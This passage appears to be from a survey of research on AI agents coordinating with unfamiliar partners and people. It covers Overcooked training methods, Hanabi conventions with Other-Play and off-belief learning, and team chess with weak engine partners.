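Carroll and colleagues also tested planning programs in two of the kitchens. One program computed a nearly optimal plan for both players, carried out its own first step, then replanned after seeing what its partner had done. It did well with a copy of itself but much worse with the human model used for testing. Much of the loss seemed to occur because it planned for a partner who moved optimally, and the human model was much slower.

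A second program planned around a prediction of its partner's moves. It did well when the test model was its partner and it used that same model to predict the partner's moves. When it used the training model to predict them instead, it often got stuck and earned little or nothing for the rest of the game. Both models came from recordings of the same kind of play, so even a fairly close human model did not solve the problem here.

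The inaccurate prediction did so much damage partly because all players in the planning experiments chose their actions without any randomness, a simplification that kept the calculation manageable. If two such players return to an earlier situation, they make the same choices again and repeat the loop until time runs out. The human-model agents had also learned with the wrong model, but they benefited from it even though it was nearly useless to the planner. Their games included random actions, which can break a loop.

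### The study with people

In the main study, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The type of agent significantly affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The human-model agent scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. A person paired with it sometimes outscored two people playing together.

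The human-model agent did not have a clear advantage in Forced Coordination or Counter Circuit. Carroll and colleagues suggest this was because the cloned model imitated people poorly in those layouts, so the agent still had wrong expectations of its human partner.

The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. The researchers guess that people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the test model could not do. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents kept trying to take the same route to the serving counter even when a person was standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear. This adaptation helps self-play agents most because their habits are the most peculiar. The team's score therefore understates the harm from the agent's errors, since the person does extra work to make up for them. The comparison with simulation is rough, however, because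 the researchers improved the agents' training settings after the study and reran only the simulations.

The result also depends somewhat on which games are counted. The analysis excluded 41 games, including many in which people made little effort to cook and mainly watched the agent or got in its way. With these games included, the advantage over the population agent remained significant, but the advantage over the self-play agent was not quite significant (p = .06). The excluded players were among the partners the agents were least likely to expect.

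### Human likeness or wider practice

A cloned human model behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent trained with it encounters a wider range of situations. That variety, rather than the model's resemblance to people, may explain why the human-model agents improved. If so, any sufficiently noisy partner might have worked as well.

Carroll and colleagues considered this unlikely for two reasons. First, agents trained in a population had the same problem, even though population training should provide more varied practice. This argument is weak because the population had only three agents, and agents that train together for a shared reward tend to become alike, as Strouse and colleagues point out. Second, the joint planner did badly with the test model even though it can plan from any situation without practice. This is better evidence that wrong expectations matter, although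 it comes from only two kitchens and a program that expected perfect play.

They conceded that practice in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss. They proposed testing this by training one agent to work in arbitrary kitchens, where it would have to learn more general ways of coordinating. Researchers later ran this experiment and several related ones.

### Fictitious Co-Play

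Strouse and colleagues developed a method called Fictitious Co-Play, which uses no human data. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept three versions of each: one from before training, one from when the agent earned about half its final score, and one from the end of training. They then trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 versions. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them. The new agent also had a memory, which let it respond to what its partner had done earlier in the game.

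The following table gives average soups delivered per game. It compares the full method with versions that trained only with fully trained partners.

| Test partner | All three versions | Fully trained only | Fully trained only, with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned human model | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Practice with weaker partners mattered more than the number of separately trained partners. When paired with the cloned human model, an agent that had trained with all three versions of four partners delivered 8.4 soups, while one that had trained with 32 fully trained partners delivered 4.7.

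Next, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32, or an agent trained with a cloned human model (p < .001 for each). People also preferred it to all three, though only narrowly over the agent trained with a human model (p = .047). In kitchens with two pots, it used both almost equally, as people did. The other agents strongly favoured one pot, which made them less useful to a person who had started filling the other.

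An agent therefore does not need human data to work well with people. Partners that were not designed to resemble people prepared it better than a model of people did, as the wider-practice explanation predicts. But the comparison used a single human model, made from half the data in five recorded games per kitchen, and a better model might have prepared the agent better. Strouse and colleagues cite a finding by Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) that training with several cloned partners made agents more robust. Fictitious Co-Play varies both the situations an agent encounters and the habits of its partners, so its success does not show which matters more.

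Old versions of an agent are also poor stand-ins for less skilled people. An untrained network acts at random, and a half-trained one has only partly learned a routine that suits a copy of itself. A human beginner usually knows what a soup requires but may move slowly or change plans. Strouse and colleagues found that people spend much of the game standing still, as do Fictitious Co-Play's training partners, while fully trained agents rarely do. This simpler resemblance may be why training with early versions helped.

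### Partners with other preferences

All versions of a self-play partner, strong or weak, have learned from the game's reward. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* that people may want something else. They designed a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where players can make onion or tomato soup, but tomatoes require much more walking. All the training partners produced by Fictitious Co-Play learned to cook onions. When a person began a tomato soup, the agent trained with those partners added onions to the pot, which made the soup worthless.

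Their alternative, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, trains agents in pairs. One tries to earn the game's reward, and the other follows a hidden reward that randomly weights events such as picking up a dish or placing an onion. The researchers keep the partners that behave most differently, add some that follow the game's reward, and train the final agent with this mixed group.

With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, this agent scored 278 points, while three methods without hidden rewards scored between 16 and 23. When people chose onions, it scored 340, slightly below Fictitious Co-Play's 344. In free play, people in a study of 60 volunteers also rated it the most helpful. But when they played for points in the original kitchens, it was clearly better only in Counter Circuit, the most complex of the three used.

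Yu and colleagues prove that any human policy that does not adapt to its partner forms part of an equilibrium for some hidden reward. This is a weak guarantee, because if the hidden reward is always zero, every policy is a best response. The method's value depends on which rewards the designer includes and how often each occurs. These choices form a prior over human policies, an assumption made in advance about how likely each kind of behaviour is. The researchers suggest using human data to choose the rewards, which would bring back some of the data collection the method avoids.

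Results in the same paper are a reason for caution about rankings of these methods. The researchers' version of Fictitious Co-Play scored 283 with the human models from the 2019 study in one seat of Asymmetric Advantages, while the best previously published result was 141. Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored 300, so differences in implementation and training mattered far more here than the difference between the two methods.

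### What the original kitchens test

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested the wider-practice explanation more directly. It illustrates the explanation with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can identify the animal from the bulb's number whichever button Alice presses. Agents trained by self-play still fail with new partners, because Bob has seen only the bulbs that his own Alice uses. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random succeeds with every partner.

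To see whether Overcooked has the same problem, the researchers trained ten self-play agents for each kitchen and paired them with one another in cross-play. They then repeated the training with more varied starting positions. At intervals, they had agents from different runs play together and saved every tenth position. Each agent then continued self-play from these saved positions, so it still trained only with a copy of itself but practised in positions that other partners might create.

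| Kitchen | Standard, with own copy | Standard, cross-play | Varied starts, with own copy | Varied starts, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starting positions more than doubled the cross-play scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit and nearly removed the loss in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original kitchens mainly test whether agents can handle unfamiliar positions, so they are unsuitable for measuring coordination with strangers.

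The evidence is strong for Forced Coordination but weaker for Coordination Ring, where the agents still scored 71 points less in cross-play than with their own copies. Players there have to choose a direction around the loop, which is a matter of convention. Besides broadening the agents' practice, the method may have encouraged similar habits, because all ten agents trained from the same collection of positions, even though they never trained together.

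Cross-play between programs also misses some problems that arise with people. In Cramped Room, standard self-play agents scored almost as well in cross-play as in self-play, yet the 2019 study found that training with a human model helped in that kitchen. Gessler and colleagues tried the publicly available agents from that study and found that they could fail in Cramped Room if a person left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion. The agents trained with a human model had similar problems.

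### Practice in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran the experiment proposed in 2019. Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens, and players can complete the task in every one. They trained a single agent by self-play in kitchens from this program, excluding the five original kitchens.

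In cross-play, the new agents outscored agents trained specifically for the original kitchens, even in those kitchens. Self-play usually produces private habits, but a habit such as going to the third square from the left is useless when the kitchen keeps changing. The agents therefore had to learn more general habits, such as keeping out of each other's way.

Jha and colleagues also tested their agents with 80 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The agents scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play (p < .001) but lower than E3T, both of which had trained in those kitchens. E3T adds random actions to its self-play partner and trains a network to predict the partner's actions. Its success is consistent with the idea that a noisy partner can be useful without resembling a person, although the prediction network may also have contributed.

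People nevertheless preferred the agents trained in many kitchens, which collided with them least often and seemed the most adaptable. The researchers suggest that this adaptability also lowered the score, because an agent that follows a person's lead earns less when the person has a poor plan. An agent can also score highly despite bad teamwork, by doing most of the work alone or forcing the person to adapt. The gold standard measures only points, so it does not reveal either problem.

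### Choosing practice by return or regret

With so many possible kitchens and partners, a designer has to choose which ones an agent should practise with most. Some training methods prioritise those where the agent has the highest regret. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) instead prioritises those with the lowest return, which is the reward the team earned.

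One paper trained agents on 6,000 generated kitchens with earlier versions of themselves as partners, then tested them in five new kitchens. When the partner was a program that imitates people, using return worked better than using regret in all five. In a study with 20 people, the paper's agent scored higher than agents trained with other methods in four kitchens, but not in the hardest one.

Regret has the same definition in common-payoff games as in zero-sum games, and it has an advantage over return there, although You and colleagues argue that it suits zero-sum games and does not measure coordination. Suppose an agent earns 40 points in one kitchen, where the maximum for any team is 40, and 120 in another, where the maximum is 200. A curriculum that prioritizes low returns would train the agent in the first kitchen, where it has nothing left to learn. A curriculum that prioritizes high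 regret would train it in the second, where it could earn 80 more points.

The more likely problem is how the training programs estimated regret. The best possible result in a generated kitchen is usually unknown, so the programs used a substitute called positive value loss, which is high when an agent does better than it predicted. This measures how far an agent exceeds its own prediction more than how far it falls short of the best possible result. As training continued, the curriculum based on this substitute increasingly selected easy kitchens, where an agent's true regret should be small. The experiment therefore shows that choosing by return works better than choosing by this estimate of regret, a narrower result than the researchers claim. They acknowledge that choosing by return can fill training with kitchens and partners that are too difficult to learn from, and they plan to look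 for another measure.

### Kitchens with hidden recipes

Every player in the original game can see the whole kitchen, so partners don't need to tell each other anything. OvercookedV2, a new version by Gessler and colleagues, limits each player's view and shows the recipe to only one of them. The other has to find out what to cook, and in these tests a wrong dish could lose the team points.

The table gives scores in the simpler version of each new type of kitchen. In the first, the informed player can press a button that shows the recipe to both players, but doing so carries a small penalty. In the second, the players learn whether a dish was right only after serving it. In the third, the uninformed player must work out the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses.

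| How players can learn the recipe | Self-play, with own copy | Self-play, cross-play | Varied starts, cross-play | Fictitious Co-Play, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 154 | −55 | −17 | 46 |
| Feedback after serving | 145 | −81 | −55 | 6 |
| Partner's ingredients | 172 | 36 | 112 | 1 |

Self-play agents developed private signals, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter. An unfamiliar partner did not understand these signals, and the pair either stopped working or kept serving the wrong dish. More varied starting positions helped a lot in the third kitchen but left the average score below zero in the other two. Fictitious Co-Play averaged above zero in all three but scored poorly even with its own copy, possibly because the researchers used a small population of partners. Training based on the game's symmetries, which researchers first tested on Hanabi,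 also left a large gap.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses only the third of the new kitchens to test whether agents can communicate through what they pay attention to. An agent receives information about its partner's attention only within the area the agent itself can see, so the recipe remains hidden.

The second kitchen is a different problem because solving it requires a policy that responds to what happens during the game. An onion on the counter has no fixed meaning, so the players have to try a signal, see whether the resulting dish earns a reward, and remember for the rest of the game what the signal meant.

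## Hanabi: partners who are skilled but follow other conventions

In the card game Hanabi, two programs that each average about 24 points out of 25 with their own copies can average less than 3 when they play together. They score poorly together because each interprets its partner's hints by conventions that the partner does not follow.

### Too few hints

Hanabi is a game for two to five players who share one score. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to play the cards of each colour in order. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in one partner's hand. The team starts with eight hints and regains one by discarding a card or completing a colour. The team loses one of its three lives when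 a player plays a card out of order. The score is the number of cards played correctly, or zero if the team loses all its lives.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players the colour and number of all 25 cards they need to play, so good players also consider why a partner gave a hint. If someone points out a single red card early in the game, even first-time players infer that the card is probably playable, since there would be little other reason to mention it.

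Experienced players take this reasoning further. Suppose the team needs the red 1 and the white 2, and Ann tells Carl that one of his cards is a 2. The card is the red 2, but Carl will assume it is the white one and play it. Ben, who plays before Carl, can see that the card is red. He concludes that Ann's hint would be a bad one unless he held the red 1 himself, so he plays his newest card. Carl's red 2 is now playable, and one hint has led to two plays. If Ben doesn't know this technique, he won't play the red 1, and the team loses a life when Carl plays his 2.

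### How a hint acquires a private meaning

The arbitrary signals that self-play agents develop, such as a colour hint that marks the newest card as playable, can begin by accident. Suppose an untrained agent plays its newest card slightly more often after a "blue" hint than after other hints. Its partner, a copy of itself, then scores slightly higher by hinting "blue" when the newest card is playable. Playing the newest card after "blue" therefore succeeds more often, and the two habits strengthen each other until the signal is reliable. Another training run starts with different accidents and may settle on a different colour or card.

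Bard and colleagues found such differences between separately trained copies of an agent called ACHA. One used colour hints to show that its partner could discard the fourth card, while another used different colours to show which card to play. By contrast, separate runs of another agent, Rainbow, learned nearly identical strategies, in which a number hint typically meant that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect this is partly because Rainbow remembers only the last action, which limits the strategies it can learn.

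### Skilled agents in cross-play

In two-player games, Bard and colleagues paired ten ACHA agents and one Rainbow agent with one another. Each agent scored at least 20 with a copy of itself but far less with other partners, and some scored essentially zero with every other agent.

SmartBot, a hand-written program, interprets its partner's actions as if the partner also followed SmartBot's rules. When paired with ACHA, it crashed because ACHA made moves that those rules excluded. Simple repairs stopped the crashes, but the pair still scored zero.

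Hu and colleagues (2020) ran a larger cross-play test with 12 agents trained by a self-play method called SAD. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with one another. All of this loss was avoidable, because each partner could score about 24 with a suitable teammate, its own copy. An agent's average regret was therefore at least 21.45 points. In Overcooked, by contrast, even the best available agent lost some points because of the human model's limited skill.

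The rule that a team scores zero when it loses all its lives makes these losses larger. Many earlier studies let a failed team keep its points, and Bard and colleagues found that the choice of rule matters considerably when partners are unfamiliar with each other.

### Why equilibrium policies are interchangeable in zero-sum games

Players of a two-player zero-sum game can safely follow different equilibria. Suppose the game has value v, and player 1 takes its policy from one equilibrium while player 2 takes its policy from another. By the minimax theorem, player 1's policy guarantees player 1 at least v against any opponent, and player 2's policy limits any opponent to at most v. Player 1 therefore earns exactly v when they play each other. Neither player can do better by switching, because the other's guarantee still holds, so the new pair of policies is also an equilibrium.

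The proof works because each equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game is good on its own. *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (2023) points out that two policies form an equilibrium of such a game exactly when each guarantees its player the game's value. In a common-payoff game, a policy may be good only when paired with a particular partner's policy.

A simplified hint game shows the difference. One of the partner's two cards is playable, and each is equally likely to be that card. The hinter can see which one it is but can only say "red" or "blue". The partner then plays a card, and both players score 1 if that card is playable.

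| | Partner takes "red" to mean the newer card | Partner takes "red" to mean the older card |
|---|---|---|
| Hinter says "red" for the newer card | 1 | 0 |
| Hinter says "red" for the older card | 0 | 1 |

In every case, "blue" means the other card. Both conventions are equilibria and reach the joint optimum, but a hinter using one always fails with a partner using the other. Separately trained programs may have had the same problem in seven-player Diplomacy.

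### Other-Play: removing arbitrary labels

Hu and colleagues (2020) developed Other-Play to stop agents from relying on labels that a stranger might use differently. They illustrate it with a version of the ten-lever game in which one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1 when both players choose it. Self-play still settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, because an agent earns the most that way with its copy. But two strangers who each choose one of those nine at random will match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. If both choose the 0.9 lever, they earn 0.9 every time.

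Other-Play finds this solution by using the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its situations and actions without changing the rules or payoffs. Self-play maximises the team's average payoff, J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a symmetry chosen at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In the lever game, relabelling can swap the nine better levers with one another but cannot swap any of them with the odd one. A policy that always pulls the third lever therefore meets a partner who is equally likely to pull any of the nine, while a policy that pulls the odd lever meets a partner who does the same.

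In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. During training, each agent sees the colours under its own random rearrangement, so one agent's "blue" may be the other's "green". A convention that gives "blue" a special meaning no longer works. The following table shows the effect on SAD, with and without an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable or can be discarded.

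| Training method | With own copy | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely lowered the agents' scores when they played with their own copies. The prediction task alone improved cross-play slightly more than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues think this task encourages agents to act on the factual content of hints.

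Other-Play assumes that a partner's policy is the same as the agent's own except for how it breaks the symmetries. Hu and colleagues prove that if two designers both use the method, neither can gain by switching to another, and no other equilibrium of this kind has a higher payoff. The proof does not cover partners who learned in some other way, and designers have to identify the symmetries themselves. Agents can also still learn secret conventions that treat all colours alike. One agent trained with Other-Play used every colour hint to mean "play the fifth card". Agents with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly in cross-play, but those with more complex networks learned a wider range of strategies and did worse.

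Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, helped test Other-Play. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent, which had also trained on the prediction task, and one with a leading self-play agent. Teams that ran out of lives kept their points.

| Agent | Average score with people | Games in which the team lost all its lives |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 15.75 | 45% |
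| Self-play | 9.15 | 85% |

For each shuffled deck, one person played with the Other-Play agent and a different person played with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two (p = .004). It did about as well as a hand-written agent that other researchers had designed to play with people. That agent averaged around 15 points in a separate study.

Hu and colleagues consider a high cross-play score necessary for playing well with strangers, and it is much easier to measure than play with people, but this experiment shows that it is not sufficient. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Agents from one training method can agree on conventions that people do not share.

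### Off-belief learning: taking hints literally

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, found a way to prevent more of these conventions without identifying a game's symmetries. The agent interprets past actions as if they came from a fixed reference policy, π₀, and learns a new policy, π₁. It chooses its next action a according to

Q(a | h) = Σₛ P(s | h, π₀) × Q₁(s, a).

Here h is what the agent has seen so far, and s is a possible full state of the game, including the hidden cards. P(s | h, π₀) is the probability of that state if all players had followed π₀ so far. Q₁(s, a) is the average payoff from taking action a in that state if all players follow π₁ afterwards.

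The simplest reference policy chooses actions at random. Suppose a player learns from a hint that a card is green, and that one third of the green cards it could be are playable. The card is certainly playable if the partner hints at green cards only when they are playable, but the probability stays at one third if the partner hints at random, because the hint then reveals only the color. An agent with a random reference policy interprets every hint as if it were given at random. It still gives useful hints, because it expects its partner to make good use of the facts on later turns.

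The reference policy fixes how agents interpret every past action, so the best choices can be worked out backwards from the end of the game. Separate training runs should therefore reach the same policy. Hu and colleagues (2021) prove that this policy is unique if agents choose between actions of nearly equal value by a fixed random rule.

"Off-Belief Learning" compares its method with self-play in a game where Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. She can also end the game, which earns the team 1 point. Self-play agents use the bulb and earn 10 with their own partners, but in cross-play, about half the pairs have opposite conventions for the light and lose 10. Off-belief agents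 remove the barrier and earn 5 with every partner. An agent trained as a best response to a random partner ends the game for the 1 point, because that partner guesses randomly even after seeing the animal. Off-belief learning avoids this because it treats only the partner's past actions as random.

Taking every hint literally wastes information, so the researchers repeated the process. The level 1 policy becomes the reference for level 2, whose agents assume that earlier hints were sensible attempts to share facts. Level 3 uses level 2 as its reference, and so on. The table gives two-player Hanabi scores. Clone Bot learned to imitate people from recorded online games.

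| Training method | With own copy | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents scored nearly 21 without any conventions. Level 4 agents scored about as well with their own copies as Other-Play agents did with theirs, and almost as well in cross-play. When paired with Clone Bot, they scored almost twice as high as Other-Play agents did.

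However, more levels did not help with every partner. With an agent that mainly used colour hints to indicate playable cards, the average score rose from 13.21 at level 1 to 21.78 at level 4. With an agent that used number hints to do this, the score peaked at 15.99 at level 2 and fell to 14.46 at level 4. Each level adds an assumption about why the partner acted as it did, and that assumption can be wrong for some partners.

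Off-belief learning also depends on players taking turns. In a game with a single simultaneous move, there are no past actions to interpret, so the method is the same as self-play. It would choose one of the nine better levers, while Other-Play chooses the odd one. Hu and colleagues (2021) can make the result unique by treating the moves as a hidden sequence, but the policy may then depend on who moves first. They also point out that people, unlike their agents, adapt to each other and establish conventions during a game.

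### Playing with people and with models of people

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared experts who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours with two agents that learn from human games. Both agents scored higher than the experts when playing with a diverse range of unfamiliar human partners. The experts clearly led when playing with other experts, although each group played few games. Expert players usually play with people they know and refine their strategies together, so part of their skill may help only with partners who share their conventions.

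Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built artificial partners from more than 147,000 games that people had played online. They trained programs to imitate the players, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. In two-player games, the self-play stage reduced the share of games in which the programs lost all their lives from 11–18% to 0.1% or less.

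Other researchers can test their agents with these partners but may train on only 3,079 of the human games, 1,858 of them two-player games. The table shows the first two-player results. The last row is a benchmark that uses the full set of games and is ineligible for the competition.

| Agent | Human games used in training | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | none | 21.04 | 22 |
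| Best response to a cloned human model | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 19 |
| Cloned human model, improved by self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.16 | 14 |
| Cloned human model | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |
| Best response to a cloned human model | 101,096 | 22.59 | 23 |

The artificial partners averaged 22.76 with one another, and off-belief learning came within two points of that without any human data. None of the agents trained on the small data set did as well as off-belief learning. With all the data, however, a best response to a cloned human model scored 1.55 points more than off-belief learning. Human data therefore helps, but current methods need a lot of it. This best response also had an advantage, because its human model came from the same games as the test partners.

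Imitating people well did not make an agent a good partner for them. The challenge separately tests how well agents predict human moves. The cloned human model made the best predictions of any competing agent but scored lowest in play. A best response to a cloned model scored second highest, despite making some of the worst predictions. A cloned model tends to make mistakes in situations that were rare in its data, whereas an agent trained to respond to the model practises recovering from them.

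Fictitious Co-Play worked well in Overcooked but scored only 14.01 in Hanabi, despite training with 144 versions of 36 partners. Those partners all came from self-play, so they may not have used the conventions that people use.

It is uncertain how these scores would carry over to real people, because Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested their artificial partners against human players. The two-player versions chose the same move as the person in 63% of recorded situations and gave hints about as often as people did. But all the recorded games came from a community that uses a published set of conventions, and the board game club members in the 2020 experiment may have played quite differently.

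### Language models as partners

Language models may already know human conventions from the text they were trained on. Dizdarević and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in text before answering, without any special training in Hanabi. In two-player games with the artificial partners, it averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when its instructions described the community's conventions. Some of its original loss therefore came from not knowing or not using the conventions, although it still lost all its lives in at least half its games. With three players, the same description raised its average only from 14.38 to 14.62. Each result comes from only 100 games.

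*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models, mostly in teams of copies of the same model. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people and more than 23 for the best specialised programs. These scores are not comparable with those from the 2025 challenge, because teams in this study kept their points after losing all their lives. Under this scoring, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in two-player games with a copy of itself. The strongest models in the study, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

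Language models also make errors unrelated to conventions. In one version of the test, the game software kept track of what each player could deduce from earlier hints. When four of the best models had to keep track of this themselves, their average scores fell by 1.2 to about 3.7 points. These models would lose points even with a partner who understood every hint as intended.

Language models' cross-play results look quite different from those of self-play agents. Ramesh and colleagues put one copy of Grok 3 Mini, which averaged 14.9 with its own copies, into teams of o4-mini, which averaged 11.3 with its own. The mixed teams scored between the two. The models may have avoided private conventions because nobody trained them together on Hanabi, and they probably learned the game from similar human texts. But the experiment tested only one pair of models, and Ramesh and colleagues call the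 evidence preliminary. Both models also scored far below perfect with their own copies, so they had fewer finely tuned signals to lose than two agents that each score 24.

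## Chess in teams: a strong engine with a weak teammate

A chess engine that almost never beats a stronger one alone can beat it when each has to share its side's moves with the same weak player. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes games between two teams, each with a strong engine and a weak one. Each strong engine has both a weak partner and a weak opponent in the same game, so the effects of modelling the partner and modelling the opponent can be measured on the same scale.

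### Two ways to share the moves

The weak engine is Maia 1100, which learned to imitate people rated around 1100 on the chess site Lichess, about the 20th percentile of skill. It doesn't search ahead. The usual strong engine is Leela, an open-source program based on AlphaZero that learned by self-play. The version in these tests has a superhuman rating of about 3050.

In the coin-flip format, a fair coin decides before every move whether the team's strong or weak member makes it, and the two cannot consult. In the other format, "hand and brain", which people also play, the strong engine is the brain and names a type of piece, such as a knight. Maia is the hand and picks a move with a piece of that type, partly at random.

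Leela plays as if every later move will be strong, so it overestimates both Maias. It undervalues some moves because the opposing Maia often misses the best reply, and overvalues others because its own Maia may not find the right follow-up.

### Agents that expect weak play

Hamade and colleagues built three agents that take Maia into account. The tree-search agent adds search to Maia. It explores the moves to which Maia assigns high probability and evaluates positions with Maia, using nothing from Leela.

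The look-ahead agent looks two moves ahead, to the opponents' reply and its own team's next move. Either member of each team may make that team's move, so there are four equally likely combinations of players. For each of its five best candidate moves, the agent uses models of the other engines to predict play in all four cases, and a strong engine estimates the resulting chances of winning. The agent plays the move with the highest average. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves that Maia might make with each type of piece.

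The fine-tuned agent starts as Leela and trains further on a set of 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

The table gives each agent's win share, which counts a draw as half a win. In the team games, every team had Maia 1100 as its weak member.

| Strong member | Coin flip, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
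| Tree search | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (coin-flip version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents beat Leela in both team formats and lost badly to it in ordinary chess. Being weaker than Leela doesn't by itself explain why they suited Maia better, because a second Maia, also weaker than Leela, was a terrible senior partner (last row).

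Like KataGo in Go, Leela is far from equilibrium in the coin-flip format. Both Maias follow fixed policies, so this format is effectively a two-player zero-sum game between the strong engines, with Maia's moves as part of the environment. An equilibrium policy would score at least 50% on average against any opponent, but Leela's team scored only 33.5% against the look-ahead agent's team. Leela's policy is therefore exploitable by at least 16.5 percentage points in this format, however good it is at ordinary chess.

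Training for the team format also involved a trade-off between team results and strength in ordinary chess. When the researchers fine-tuned a version of Leela on Leela's moves but not Maia's, it scored 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, about three times the standard fine-tuned agent's score, but its team scored only 52%.

### Tricking and helping

To find out where the gains came from, Hamade and colleagues used Leela to estimate the chance of winning before and after each move. A move's loss is the drop in that chance, in percentage points, so a perfect move loses nothing. The table shows the average loss per move in coin-flip games between the look-ahead agent's team and Leela's.

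| | Look-ahead agent's team | Leela's team |
|---|---|---|
| Strong engine | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| Maia | 3.37 | 4.21 |

The look-ahead agent lost 0.21 points more per move than Leela, but its Maia lost 0.84 points less than Leela's Maia, even though the two Maias were identical programs. The gap between the Maias was largest when their teams were close to winning, because a weak player can lose the most then.

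A strong engine can cause such a gap by setting problems that the opposing Maia fails to solve, which the researchers call tricking, or by leaving positions that its own Maia can handle, which they call helping. Because the teams faced different positions, the researchers compared how the same Maia did after a move by the strong engine and after a move by that engine's weak teammate, rather than comparing the two Maias with each other. For example, the opposing Maia lost 1.38 points more when it replied to the look-ahead agent than when it replied to the agent's Maia.

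The effect of helping a teammate takes longer to appear because an opponent moves before the teammate does, so the researchers measured it separately for each possible opponent. All figures are in percentage points of win probability.

| Strong engine | Tricking | Helping, after a move by the opposing strong engine | Helping, after a move by the opposing Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | 1.38 | 1.88 | 0.61 |
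| Leela, playing against it | −0.27 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Tree search | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The look-ahead agent helped its teammate three times as much when the opposing Leela had replied as when the opposing Maia had. Hamade and colleagues attribute this to the agent preferring to trick the opposing Maia when that Maia replies. However, the agent moves before the coin decides who replies, so it can't choose between helping its teammate and tricking its opponent based on who replies. The difference must come from how the same moves work out against strong and weak replies.

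The tree-search and fine-tuned agents relied more on steering the game towards certain kinds of position. In positions that Leela's team had reached, Maia lost 3.60 points per move after a move by Leela and 3.89 after one by the tree-search agent. In positions that the tree-search agent's team had reached, it lost 4.50 and 4.85 points respectively. The kind of position mattered about three times as much as which engine had just moved. For the look-ahead agent, the latest move mattered more.

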